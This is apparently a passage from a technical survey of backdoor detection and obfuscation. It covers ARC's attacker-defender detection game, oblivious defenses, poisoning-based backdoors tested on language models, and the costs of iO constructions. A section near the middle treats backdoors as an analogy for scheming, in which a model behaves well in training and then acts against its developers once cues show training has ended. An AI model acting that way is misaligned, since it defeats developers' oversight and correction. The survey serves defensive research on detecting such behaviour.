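The choice of lattice has become more important since November 2026, when Anthropic published AI-found results on lattice cryptography. Structured lattices have algebraic regularity that makes encryption faster. Plain LWE uses unstructured lattices, which lack this regularity. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by cryptographers who reviewed the work, describes a quantum algorithm that solves some structured versions of LWE in about $n^{\log n}$ steps when the number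 of structured components stays fixed. The reviewers found that the attack requires far too many computing resources to threaten current standards.

However, an exponent of about $(\log n)^2$ grows more slowly than every power of $n$, so this attack does contradict the subexponential hardness that iO constructions usually need. A post-quantum obfuscator that relied on those structured versions of LWE for speed would lose its security proof. Anthropic reported no improvement in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices, and other findings in the same work strengthen the theoretical case for them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) also states that the results do not weaken unstructured lattices, though Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The reduction by Branco and colleagues uses plain LWE, so the attack does not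 affect it.

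## Theorems on detecting a rare hidden behavior

Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) can hide a trigger from a reviewer who reads the whole design before approving it. But after approval, a defender can also check each request the system receives. They then only have to work out whether that particular request is a trigger, not whether the system has one somewhere.

### Checking a whole model or a single input

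One common backdoor in image classifiers uses a patch, a small block of pixels that forces a particular answer whatever else the picture shows. To check for such a backdoor in advance, a reviewer must determine whether there is a patch that works on every picture. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that for ReLU networks, a standard type, this problem is complete for the class $\Sigma_2^P$, which makes it as hard as any problem that asks whether there is an $A$ that works for every $B$ (where checking one pair is easy). Even a correctly guessed patch has to be confirmed on every possible picture, whereas a single run can confirm a guessed input on which a circuit outputs 1.

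This is a worst-case result, so some check might still work on the networks people actually train. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proved that the trainer of certain kinds of networks can plant backdoors that reviewers can't reliably detect, even with access to all the weights.

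A run-time check takes the model and one input, and either allows or blocks the model's answer. It has to run on every request for as long as the system is in use, but nobody has to search for the trigger, because whoever wants to use the backdoor must submit it.

Sometimes the run-time check is easy. If a request makes the scheduler mail a calendar to an outside address, a filter on outgoing mail can stop it. The check is difficult when the output could be right or wrong. Suppose the network approves or declines requests for the boardroom, and a backdoor makes it decline one that it would otherwise have approved. The defender sees the refusal but doesn't know what the unmodified network would have done.

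### The detection game

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned this case into a game between an attacker and a defender. Both know a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that take $n$-bit inputs and output 0 or 1, and the attacker also knows the defender's method. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $D$ over inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
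2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ on a random input from $D$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives $f$ with a fresh random input $x$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

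The defender wins if it accepts the original function, rejects the backdoored one, or faces an $f^*$ that breaks the rules in step 3. It has the full code of the function it received and can run it on random inputs from $D$, but if it received $f^*$, it never sees the outputs of $f$. Guessing wins half the time, and the class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

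If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. There would then be no way, in general, to tell the original function from the backdoored one, since either could have been the starting point. Drawing the trigger at random removes this symmetry.

The attacker also has to choose $f$ before seeing the trigger. Suppose the class consists of point functions, which output 1 on a single input, and every input is equally likely. An attacker who knew $x^*$ in advance could let $f$ output 1 on $x^*$ and let $f^*$ output 1 on some other random input. Whether the defender received $f$ or $f^*$, it would almost always have a function that outputs 1 on one random input, and an unrelated input on which the function outputs 0, so it could only guess. If the attacker has to commit to $f$ first, a random trigger almost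 never hits the input on which $f$ outputs 1. The backdoored function must then output 1 on the trigger, so the defender wins almost every time by rejecting whenever the output is 1.

### Learning and VC dimension

The defender's chances depend on how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling those inputs with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. A class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters.

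The linear rules on four bits, which a tester can reconstruct with five queries, have VC dimension 5. Any choice of outputs on those five inputs determines a rule that produces them, so the rules shatter this set of inputs. They can't shatter any set of six, because six inputs have 64 possible labelings and there are only 32 rules. For a neural network, the VC dimension is similar to the number of weights, according to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*.

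The VC dimension also determines roughly how many examples it takes to learn a function. Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner receives random inputs from $D$ with the outputs of $f$, and two limits $a$ and $b$. With probability at least $1-b$, it must produce a hypothesis $h$ such that

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \ne f(x)] \le a,$$

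for every distribution $D$ and every $f$ in the class. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if some learner does this in time polynomial in $n$, $1/a$ and $1/b$, and its hypotheses also run in polynomial time.

### Defenders with unlimited time

Write $d$ for the VC dimension of the class. Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender without time limits can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

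where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. Their proof places it between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, except that it never falls below one half.

The defender tries to predict what the original function would output on the suspect input, and rejects if the function it holds outputs something else. To make the prediction, it learns from the function it holds. Even if this is $f^*$, its outputs agree with those of $f$ on nearly all random inputs. A very large sample would probably include some input on which the two differ, so the defender uses many small samples:

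1. It draws $m-1$ random inputs, with $m$ just above $1/(5\varepsilon)$, and records the outputs.
2. From these examples it predicts the output on the suspect input, using a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. If the examples all match $f$, the prediction is wrong with probability at most $d/m$.
3. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if more than half of the predictions disagree with the actual output.

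Suppose the defender holds $f^*$ and the trigger. A vote can be wrong because its sample includes an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ, which happens with probability at most $(m-1)\varepsilon \le 1/5$. The samples are independent, so with 2,000 votes the chance that this affects a quarter or more of them is below 1 in 20,000. A vote can also be wrong because the learning method errs on correct examples. More votes don't remove this error, since they all concern the same input, but the chance that it affects a quarter or more of them is at most $4d/m$. If each kind of error affects fewer than a quarter of the votes, the majority is right.

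When the defender holds $f$, only the learning method can err, and the majority is wrong with probability at most $2d/m$. The coin flip makes the two cases equally likely, so the overall failure probability is about $3d/m$, which is less than $15d\varepsilon$.

Here are the results for a class with VC dimension 1,000.

| | $\varepsilon$ = one in a million | $\varepsilon$ = one in a hundred |
|---|---|---|
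| Examples per vote | 200,000 | 20 |
| Chance of rejecting an ordinary input | At most 1% | No useful bound |
| Chance of accepting the trigger | About 2% at most | No useful bound |
| Best possible confidence | Between 98.5% and 99.95% | 50% |

In the second case, the attacker can take 1,000 inputs that the class shatters, make them equally likely and label them at random. To plant the backdoor, the attacker flips the label of the trigger. This changes the label of one input in 1,000, within the limit of one in 100, and produces another random labeling. With or without the backdoor, the defender receives a random labeling and a random input, so no method can do better than a coin flip. The bounds are loose between these two cases. For $\varepsilon$ of one in 10,000, the best confidence could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

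In practice, triggers would be much rarer than in the game, where they make up half the cases. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an office that handles 5,000 requests a day could face up to 50 false alarms a day, even if a trigger arrives only once a year. The guarantee's conditions also become very hard to meet for large networks. With a VC dimension of 5 billion, $15d\varepsilon$ falls below one half only if $\varepsilon$ is below one in 150 billion, and each vote then takes more than 30 billion examples.

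Relearning the function is only one way to exploit the attacker's constraint. Christiano and colleagues also analyze a defender who draws a single function $h$ from the class at random, with functions close to the suspect one more likely. If $f'$ is the function the defender holds, the probability of drawing $h$ is proportional to

$$P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|},$$

where $P$ is a suitable starting distribution over the class, $|h-f'|$ is the fraction of inputs on which the functions differ, and $m$ is now a free parameter. The defender rejects if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the suspect input. With $m=1/\varepsilon$, an attacker who changes an $\varepsilon$ fraction of the outputs can multiply the probability of any particular $h$ by at most $e^2$, about 7.4, so the backdoor has limited influence on the draw. The failure probability is at most of order $d\varepsilon\log(1/(d\varepsilon))$, slightly worse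 than with voting. Christiano and colleagues nevertheless consider this approach more promising for real backdoors, because approximations to it could start from the existing weights instead of training new models.

### Defenders with limited time

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues therefore call a class efficiently defendable if, for some fixed polynomial $p$, a defender can reach confidence $1-\delta$ in time polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon < 1/p(n, 1/\delta)$.

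Every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable. The defender replaces the slow prediction method with the efficient learner and otherwise votes as before. About $200\ln(1/\delta)$ votes are enough, or roughly 920 for 99% confidence ($\delta = 0.01$).

The converse fails in the random-oracle model, where all programs can query one shared random function. The counterexample is a class of $2^n$ functions, each of which reads its outputs from a separate part of the shared function. With high probability, any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs. If inputs are drawn uniformly at random, an attacker therefore can't find a valid $f^*$, and the defender can accept every function. The proof also covers other input distributions. But no efficient learner can predict the outputs of a random function.

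The defender wins this version only because no backdoor is possible. Christiano and colleagues therefore extend the class by letting each function's code list one exceptional input and its output. The attacker can now plant a backdoor, but the defender can detect it by checking whether the suspect input is the listed exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions could replace the shared random function, which would give an example made of ordinary efficient programs.

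If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) both exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. No efficient defender can win with probability noticeably above one half, even if $f^*$ differs from $f$ on the trigger alone.

This hiding is stronger than in the theorem of Boyle, Chung and Pass, where the reviewer's difficulty was finding the trigger. Here the defender has both the code and the trigger, can run the code on the trigger, and still can't tell that anything is wrong. The obstacle is entirely computational. A class whose members have descriptions of $R$ bits contains at most $2^R$ functions, so its VC dimension $d$ is at most $R$. If the backdoor changes only one of $2^n$ equally likely inputs, then $d\varepsilon$ is tiny, and a defender with unlimited time wins almost every game.

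The theorem shows that some circuits are hard to defend, but it doesn't show that any particular scheduler is one of them. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but points out that people already struggle to understand most trained networks. The attacker's strategy relies on a secret key, and a defender who knew the key could easily win, so there is reason to ask how a model was made.

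### A fast check for decision trees

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branches left or right, and outputs the label of the leaf it reaches. Its size is its number of leaves. For trees of polynomial size and uniformly random inputs, Christiano and colleagues found a defense that takes about as long as running the tree once. The defender counts the different bits the tree tests on the way to the leaf (the leaf's depth) and rejects the input if the count is too large.

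Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The rule is to reject if

$$2^{-\text{depth}} \le \frac{0.01}{1000} = 10^{-5},$$

which means a depth of 17 or more. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 17 with probability $2^{-17}$, so all leaves at this depth or below together receive fewer than 0.8% of inputs. Now a request arrives that reaches a leaf at depth 30. Only about one input in 1.07 billion reaches that leaf, and fewer than one in a million reach any leaf at least that deep, so the defender rejects.

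Triggers end up in deep leaves because a shallow leaf covers too many inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth $k$ in the original tree and depth $k^*$ in the backdoored one. The two paths test at most $k+k^*$ different bits, so at least a fraction $2^{-(k+k^*)}$ of all inputs follow both paths, and the two trees give opposite answers on all of these inputs. If $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$, as the proof requires for these numbers, then $k+k^*$ is at least 34. The trigger is random, so with probability above 99% its leaf in the original tree is at depth 16 or less. Its leaf in the backdoored tree must then be at depth 18 or more, and the defender rejects.

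This check uses no examples. Learning algorithms for decision trees generally need at least as many examples as the input has bits, and researchers don't know whether an efficient algorithm can learn decision trees from random examples alone. Christiano and colleagues call the check "mechanistic" because it uses how the tree computes its answer, whereas voting uses only outputs.

The same idea is harder to apply to formulas made of AND and OR gates. A defender who looks for a gate receiving a combination of inputs that is rare on random requests can miss a backdoor, as a counterexample by Thomas Read shows. The original formula outputs 1 when the last two bits are both 1, and the backdoored formula also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1. Written in the obvious way, the backdoored formula has a part that outputs 1 on only one in $2^{n-1}$ random inputs, so the defender could detect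 it. But an equivalent formula exists in which every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one time in eight. A mechanistic defense would have to rewrite such formulas before inspecting them.

Christiano and colleagues asked whether circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with $n$ are efficiently defendable. Such circuits are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, so an efficient defense would show that a natural class can be easier to defend than to learn. The theorem about general circuits doesn't settle the question, because an obfuscated circuit need not be shallow. No answer appears to have been published since.

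### Triggers that are not random

ARC studied the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can later act against its developers' wishes. In the analogy, $D$ is the distribution of training inputs, $f$ is a cooperative model and $f^*$ is a scheming one. The trigger is an input with clues that training is over.

The theorem for unlimited defenders initially looks encouraging. Assuming that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, training would often expose and correct the scheming model if it differed from the cooperative one on much more than a $1/d$ fraction of training inputs. The scheming model that survives training should therefore have a small $\varepsilon$, and the theorem then guarantees that a defense exists.

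But a scheming system would not choose its triggers at random. The scheduler might misbehave only when a calendar mentions a real merger, which no test request does. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their voting defense may work only because resampling avoids a randomly placed trigger. Learning a fresh copy could also recreate the problem, since ordinary learning produced the scheming model. They are more hopeful about mechanistic defenses, which might recognize the process a model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training, but they have few examples.

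ARC also proposes versions of the game in which the attacker chooses a trigger satisfying a condition that takes a lot of computation to check, or in which the original function must come from training on a dataset. ARC has since concentrated on mechanistic explanations of neural networks, which its executive director describes in *Returning to ARC* as a way to detect and address misalignment. Some of this work estimates how often a model would produce a catastrophic output, even if none has appeared in tests. A forum post, *Where did D go?*, objects that every result so far fixes the distribution of inputs in advance. An attacker may know how real inputs differ from that distribution. For example, deployed sensors might report four significant figures while test sensors report three. The objection seems right, and it also applies to the detection game, where the trigger comes from the same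 $D$ that the defender can sample.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) let the attacker choose the input. They assume, however, that nature determines the ordinary inputs and their correct answers, and that these answers follow a simple pattern. Their defender tries to remove any backdoor without deciding whether the model has one. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

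The idea goes back to work from the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo $n$ but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. We can compute $x+y$ by picking a random number $u$, using $P$ to compute $x+u$ and $y-u$, and using $P$ again to add the results. All three calls are correct about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, even if $P$ always fails on $x+y$ itself.

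Goldwasser and colleagues define security by comparison with a model the defender would trust, such as one the defender had trained. Whatever the attacker did, the cleaned model must behave almost exactly like a model drawn from a trusted distribution that doesn't depend on the suspect model. The suspect model must have good average accuracy, which the defender can check on random labeled examples. The defender has to assume, without checking, only that the correct answers follow a particular pattern.

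One method produces an entire clean model when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the correct answers are close to a weighted sum of XOR rules whose weights are all substantial. Shallow decision trees are one example. A suspect model with good accuracy must give substantial weight to the same rules, and the Goldreich-Levin algorithm can find them by querying the model. The defender then measures each weight on fresh examples with correct answers, so the attacker has no control over the result.

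Another method cleans one answer at a time and works when the correct answers are close to a linear function of $n$ numbers. For an input $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with $x^*$, queries the model at both, and extends the line through the two answers to $x^*$. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results. Each point on its own is uniformly distributed over all inputs, so it rarely falls where the attacker has corrupted the model. Randomized smoothing, an existing defense, queries points near $x^*$ instead, and it fails here because an attacker can corrupt the whole neighborhood of $x^*$ without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

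The line method needs no labeled examples, and its number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, while learning a linear function takes on the order of $n$ examples. But the method magnifies small errors. It guarantees an answer within $\delta$ only if the model is within $\delta/(20n)$ of the truth on nearly all inputs. If a model predicts the length of a meeting from 100 numbers, it must be accurate to 0.3 seconds on nearly all inputs to guarantee an answer within ten minutes. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce the magnification to about $n^{9/10}$ when the errors in the correct answers are random noise, and extend the basic method to polynomials.

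The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Nobody has shown that the correct behavior of something like the scheduler is close to a linear function, a polynomial or a short sum of XOR rules. Where that assumption holds, a reviewer could accept the cleaned model without learning whether the original had a backdoor.

### Backdoors planted through training data

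Attackers who can only supply training examples have less control than those who write the weights. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. The attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, labels random inputs by this rule, and trains the model to misbehave on the triggers.

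If the training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from labeled examples. A defender with the same number of labeled examples from the same distribution can therefore repeat the procedure and recover the rule about as accurately, even if the rule depends on a secret key. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. This doesn't contradict the theorem about general circuits, because in the detection game the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly instead of training a model to learn it.

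Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker had 10,000 example triggers. Under a rule that depended on the number at a single secret position, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's models 85% to 93%. Under a second rule, which combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, the attacker's models reached over 80% accuracy on their own training examples, but both sides' models stayed near 50% on new inputs, no better than chance. For three backdoor attacks from earlier research, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the average accuracy of attacker and defender differed by at most two percentage points.

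The defender needs representative examples of triggers, which the weights don't automatically provide. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing tool to search the backdoored models for likely triggers. The trigger rules required up to ten particular strings to appear together. When a rule required one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but when it required ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

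The theorem covers reconstructing the rule from examples but does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists. It also excludes attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the randomness used in training, or design the training inputs around a secret key. The designer of the scheduler supplies the finished network and could have done any of these.

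## Running costs and security of obfuscators built so far

The theorem that no efficient defense works for general circuits assumes the attacker can use indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). But nobody can yet run a secure iO obfuscator on a program of useful size. The obfuscators people have run either handle very small programs or lack a security proof.

### Constructions with security proofs

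Vitalik puts the running time of iO schemes with reasonably solid proofs at "somewhere over" $\lambda^{10}$. Cryptographers usually set the security parameter $\lambda$ to 100 or 120, so that breaking the scheme takes about $2^\lambda$ steps. For 100, the estimate is

$$\lambda^{10} = 100^{10} = 10^{20}$$

steps, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion steps per second. For 120, it would take almost 20,000 years.

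This is only a lower limit. In his next post, Vitalik writes that running one of these schemes would take longer than the lifetime of the universe. At a billion steps per second, that is more than $4 \times 10^{26}$ steps, so constant factors and the size of the program must raise the total far above $\lambda^{10}$.

The obfuscator is slow because it nests several layers of encryption. It encrypts the program in a scheme that resembles fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), then treats the code that runs this scheme as a new program and encrypts that in another such scheme. The result runs under ordinary FHE, producing intermediate values of several megabytes, and goes inside another layer, which the user runs once for each input bit. Each layer carries out every step of the layer inside it in encrypted form, so the slowdowns multiply. Four layers that each made the work 100,000 times slower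 would together make it $10^{20}$ times slower.

Vitalik hopes researchers will remove these bottlenecks one at a time until an obfuscated program runs in about a day on a powerful graphics processor, which he thinks would be fast enough for many uses.

### Early prototypes and the scheduler's controller

Programmers have run some of the older candidates based on multilinear maps. In *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, Apon, Huang and colleagues (2014) obfuscated a check for a 16-bit password at a security level of only 52 bits. On a 32-core machine, the obfuscation took about seven hours, each run took about three hours, and the program filled 31 GB. A 16-bit password has only 65,536 possible values, so anyone could have found it by trying them all. An answer on Cryptography Stack Exchange gives a better result from 2017, for a program that outputs 1 only if all 32 of its input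 bits are 1. At 80 bits of security, the program took 23.5 minutes to obfuscate, filled 11.6 GB and ran in 77 milliseconds. Another implementation from 2017 handled much larger programs, which read 20 hexadecimal digits and have up to 100 internal states. Such a program can check, for example, whether the input appears inside a longer secret string. Obfuscating one took about 23 days and 400 GB of memory, and the result filled about 9 TB and took just under 25 minutes to run.

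The figures for the 32-bit AND give a rough size for an obfuscated version of the scheduler's 200-line controller. An AND of 32 bits needs 31 two-input gates, so the obfuscated program used about 374 MB per gate. If each line of the controller only adds two 32-bit numbers, which takes about 160 gates, the controller has 32,000 gates and would fill about 12 TB once obfuscated. Its source code would fill about 8 KB, so the obfuscated version would be around 1.5 billion times larger.

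The true factor would probably be higher, because a real controller does more than add numbers and these schemes need more computation per gate as programs get longer. The obfuscated controller would also be insecure, since attackers have broken many of the maps these schemes relied on. The published measurements are not enough to roughly estimate the factor for a scheme that is still unbroken.

### Diamond iO

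Constructions that need less computation rely on newer assumptions. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces one of the most computationally demanding steps in building iO from functional encryption, the repeated encryption for each input bit, with matrix multiplication. The obfuscator publishes two matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the user multiplies the ones that match the input.

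The product gives the user an encoding of each input bit $x_i$, of the form

$$c_i = s(A_i - x_iG) + e_i,$$

where $A_i$ and $G$ are public matrices, $s$ is secret and $e_i$ is small noise. If $s$ were the same for all inputs, a user could encode a bit once as 0 and once as 1 and subtract. This would leave $sG$ plus noise, from which it is easy to recover $s$. Using different public matrices for every input would prevent the attack but make the obfuscated program exponentially large. Diamond iO instead makes the secret depend on the whole input:

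$$s_x = s\,S_{1,x_1}S_{2,x_2}\cdots S_{L,x_L}.$$

Each published matrix contributes one factor, so $2L$ matrices are enough to produce $2^L$ different secrets.

In the June 2026 revision of their paper, Suegami and colleagues estimate that the new step is at least $2^{118}$ times faster than the one it replaces. It now takes less than $10^{-31}$ percent of the total running time, and decryption takes nearly all the rest. Even if the new step took only a nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than $10^{24}$ seconds, over two million times the age of the universe. If both estimates are close to the true values, the old step took about 330 times as long as the whole evaluation does now, so the whole evaluation is only a few hundred times faster than before.

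Vitalik calls this running time "planetary" instead of galactic and suggests that a few more optimizations might make the scheme usable for some purposes, though on these estimates those would have to be very large.

The Machina iO project, based at the Ethereum Foundation, is implementing the scheme. According to Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the first version encrypted only a key built into the program, not the whole circuit. It supported only linear operations in one central part of the computation, and it left out the step that turns its weaker kind of obfuscation into iO. The team also could not prove one component secure and warned that the parameters might be too optimistic. The new method for feeding in the input worked exactly as in the paper.

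According to the project's plan, *MachinaIO* by Sora and Enrico, the implementation could handle only a few input bits in June 2025. A program that small can't hide any behavior, because a reviewer can test every input. With four input bits, there are only 16 to try. The plan also cites earlier benchmarks for computing on encodings of this kind, in which a tree of NAND gates with 128 inputs took 0.64 seconds and one with 1,024 inputs took 9.4 seconds. That is 5 to 9 milliseconds per gate, millions of times slower than an ordinary processor, and these times cover only one part of the scheme.

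To obfuscate large programs, the team wants to run them under FHE and obfuscate only a small circuit that checks a proof of correct computation and then decrypts the result, so the obfuscated part would stay small however large the program was. But each proof takes more than 10 KB, or about 80,000 input bits. *Machina iO*, the roadmap from PSE, the research group that runs the project, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026 and described this as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". In a later version, PSE would also accept a concrete estimate of the hardware and running time instead of a working demonstration. In August 2026, Vitalik's *Obfuscation (Part III)* still described Diamond iO as too slow to run.

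The security proof needs two assumptions beyond learning with errors (LWE). The first, evasive LWE, concerns published matrices $K$ that satisfy $BK = P$. Anyone with a noisy version of $SB$, for a secret $S$, can multiply it by $K$ to get a noisy version of $SP$. The assumption is roughly that $K$ gives an attacker no other help. The second, a new assumption called all-product LWE, is that the encodings for all $2^L$ inputs look random together, even though their secrets are products of the same few matrices. The proof that the scheme gives iO for all circuits also treats a hash function as an idealized object.

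In 2025, two groups published attacks on evasive LWE that apply to the version used in an earlier functional encryption scheme that Diamond iO builds on. Suegami proposed two repairs: rounding the results, or fixing the design of a pseudorandom function inside the scheme so that nobody can choose a malicious one. The proof also requires some parameters to grow on the order of $2^L$ for $L$ input bits. The team ignores this requirement in its prototypes because smaller parameters don't immediately lead to an attack. That is reasonable for an experiment, but the proof doesn't cover the prototypes as a result.

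### White-box cryptography

Companies that need to hide a key in software use white-box cryptography. A payment app, for example, may have to sign transactions on a phone whose owner can read and change everything in memory. The first designs, by Chow and colleagues in the early 2000s, split a cipher into small operations and stored each one as a table with scrambled inputs and outputs. Each table's input scrambling cancels the output scrambling of the table before it.

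The WhibOx contest tests such designs in public. Designers post source code that contains a secret key, and attackers try to extract the key. In 2021 the task was to hide a key for ECDSA, a common signature scheme, in a program of at most 20 MB that signs within three seconds. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) reports that designers submitted 97 programs and attackers broke each one within 35 hours.

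Most attacks did not require anyone to understand the code. To sign a message digest $e$ with the key $d$, ECDSA picks a secret number $k$, derives $r$ from it and computes

$$s = k^{-1}(e + rd) \pmod n.$$

The number $k$ must be different for every message. A white-box program can't rely on outside randomness, because the attacker controls the machine and could fix the random source at a constant value. It therefore has to compute $k$ from $e$, and many designers did this badly. If two digests $e$ and $e'$ lead to the same $k$, they give the same $r$, and anyone can compute

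$$k = \frac{e-e'}{s-s'}, \qquad d = \frac{ks-e}{r} \pmod n.$$

One team asked each program to sign 32,896 simple digests and looked for repeated values of $r$, which broke 60% of the programs. Searching for less obvious patterns in $k$ broke 72%, and recording the numbers that a program passed to a standard arithmetic library broke 32%. Many programs were vulnerable to several methods. The team also disturbed programs while they ran and computed keys from the faulty signatures. Automated attacks broke one of the two winning programs, but attackers had to work out how the other program's code was organized before they could break it.

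The organizers ran the contest again in 2024, still with ECDSA but with fewer restrictions on how a program chose $k$. On the WhibOx (2024) scoreboard, the top two designs earned 224 and 160 points, compared with 20 for the 2021 winner. The top two attackers had the same scores as those designs. In 2021 an attacker's reward depended on the points a design had earned before it was broken, so the match suggests that attackers eventually broke both. If the organizers kept the old scoring, the best designs of 2024 took longer to break or ran more efficiently than those of 2021.

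### Local mixing

Local mixing, like commercial obfuscation tools, repeatedly makes small changes to a program that don't affect what it does. In 2024 Canetti, Chamon and colleagues tried to give this approach a theoretical basis in *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*. They use reversible circuits, in which each gate may flip one wire depending on the values of two others. These gates lose no information, and a long random sequence of them appears to scramble its input thoroughly. An ordinary gate such as AND loses information because it gives the same output for 00, 01 and 10, so a long random sequence of such gates tends to end in only a few possible outputs.

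The method starts with an obfuscator that only has to work on random circuits of limited length. Canetti and colleagues propose building this obfuscator from many small random replacements. To extend it to all circuits, the method hides each gate among random-looking gates that together do nothing, then joins neighboring pieces by obfuscating the boundary between them again.

The second part has a proof, which relies on a new assumption about splitting a circuit. Suppose a program consists of $C_1$ followed by $C_2$, and let $R$ be a random circuit. One method draws a long random circuit equivalent to the whole program. The other draws a random circuit equivalent to $C_1$ followed by $R$, then attaches a random circuit equivalent to $R^{-1}$ followed by $C_2$. $R$ and $R^{-1}$ cancel, so both methods produce circuits that compute the same function. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently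 tell which method produced a given circuit.

Canetti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption might be impossible to refute efficiently even if it is false. Nobody knows how to sample such circuits efficiently, so researchers can't generate test cases to attack. The first part of the method has only candidate constructions with informal arguments for their security.

*Faster Mixing of Higher-Dimensional Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and Kocurek, 2024) provides some supporting theory. It constructs random reversible circuits whose outputs on any $k$ inputs look almost like those of a completely random permutation. These circuits need fewer layers than earlier ones, and the number of layers grows more slowly than the number of wires. But the result only covers testers with black-box access, and an attacker on an obfuscated program can also see the gates.

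If local mixing is secure, it should need much less computation than the other approaches. Obfuscating a circuit with $m$ gates and $n$ wires produces one that still has $n$ wires and whose size is $m$ times some polynomial in $n$ and the security parameter. In Vitalik's example, converting a circuit that adds two 2-bit numbers from ordinary to reversible gates increases the gate count from 8 to 16, on 14 wires, before any mixing. The circuit must then be protected against someone running it backwards or changing helper wires that should start at fixed values. Further steps prepare it for mixing and compress the result.

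Vitalik calls the approach "a wild and risky bet" that follows many failed attempts at white-box cryptography. Its supporters compare it to the design of hash functions, which also lack security proofs based on standard hard problems but became trustworthy after decades of attacks and repairs. They hope to use AI to complete the same process in a few years. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) extends the approach to quantum circuits but leaves the design of secure local replacements to future work.

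### How small an obfuscated program can be

Some of this cost might be unavoidable. Lu, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds on the Overhead of Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, a paper from the EUROCRYPT conference, proved the first general limit on the size of iO's output. Take circuits with several output bits, and let $s$ be the number of gates. Unless randomized algorithms can efficiently solve all problems whose solutions are easy to check, no efficient iO obfuscator can keep its output within

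$$s + \frac{s}{b\log s} + \lambda^c$$

gates, where $b$ is a fixed positive constant and $c$ can be any constant.

The proof shows that such an obfuscator could break certain hash functions. Suppose an attacker has a random string $x$ and wants a different string with the same hash. A known type of conversion turns the problem of finding a string with this hash into the problem of finding a small circuit for a particular function, and turns any solution of one problem into a solution of the other. The attacker converts $x$ into a circuit, obfuscates it, which keeps it small enough to be a solution, and converts the result back into a string. Since iO hides which of the possible strings the circuit came from, the new string will probably differ from $x$. The hash function is therefore insecure. This is a contradiction, because secure hash functions of this kind must exist if iO exists and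 the problems mentioned above are hard.

For a controller with 32,000 gates, $s/\log s$ is about 2,100 gates, so with $b = 1$ the theorem requires the controller to grow by only about 7%. Lu and colleagues also cite a method that produces obfuscated programs of length $2s$ plus a polynomial in the number of input bits, where $s$ is now the length of the original program. A sufficiently large program would therefore only roughly double in size. The theorem does not rule out low-overhead obfuscation, and it sets no minimum running time because it concerns only size.

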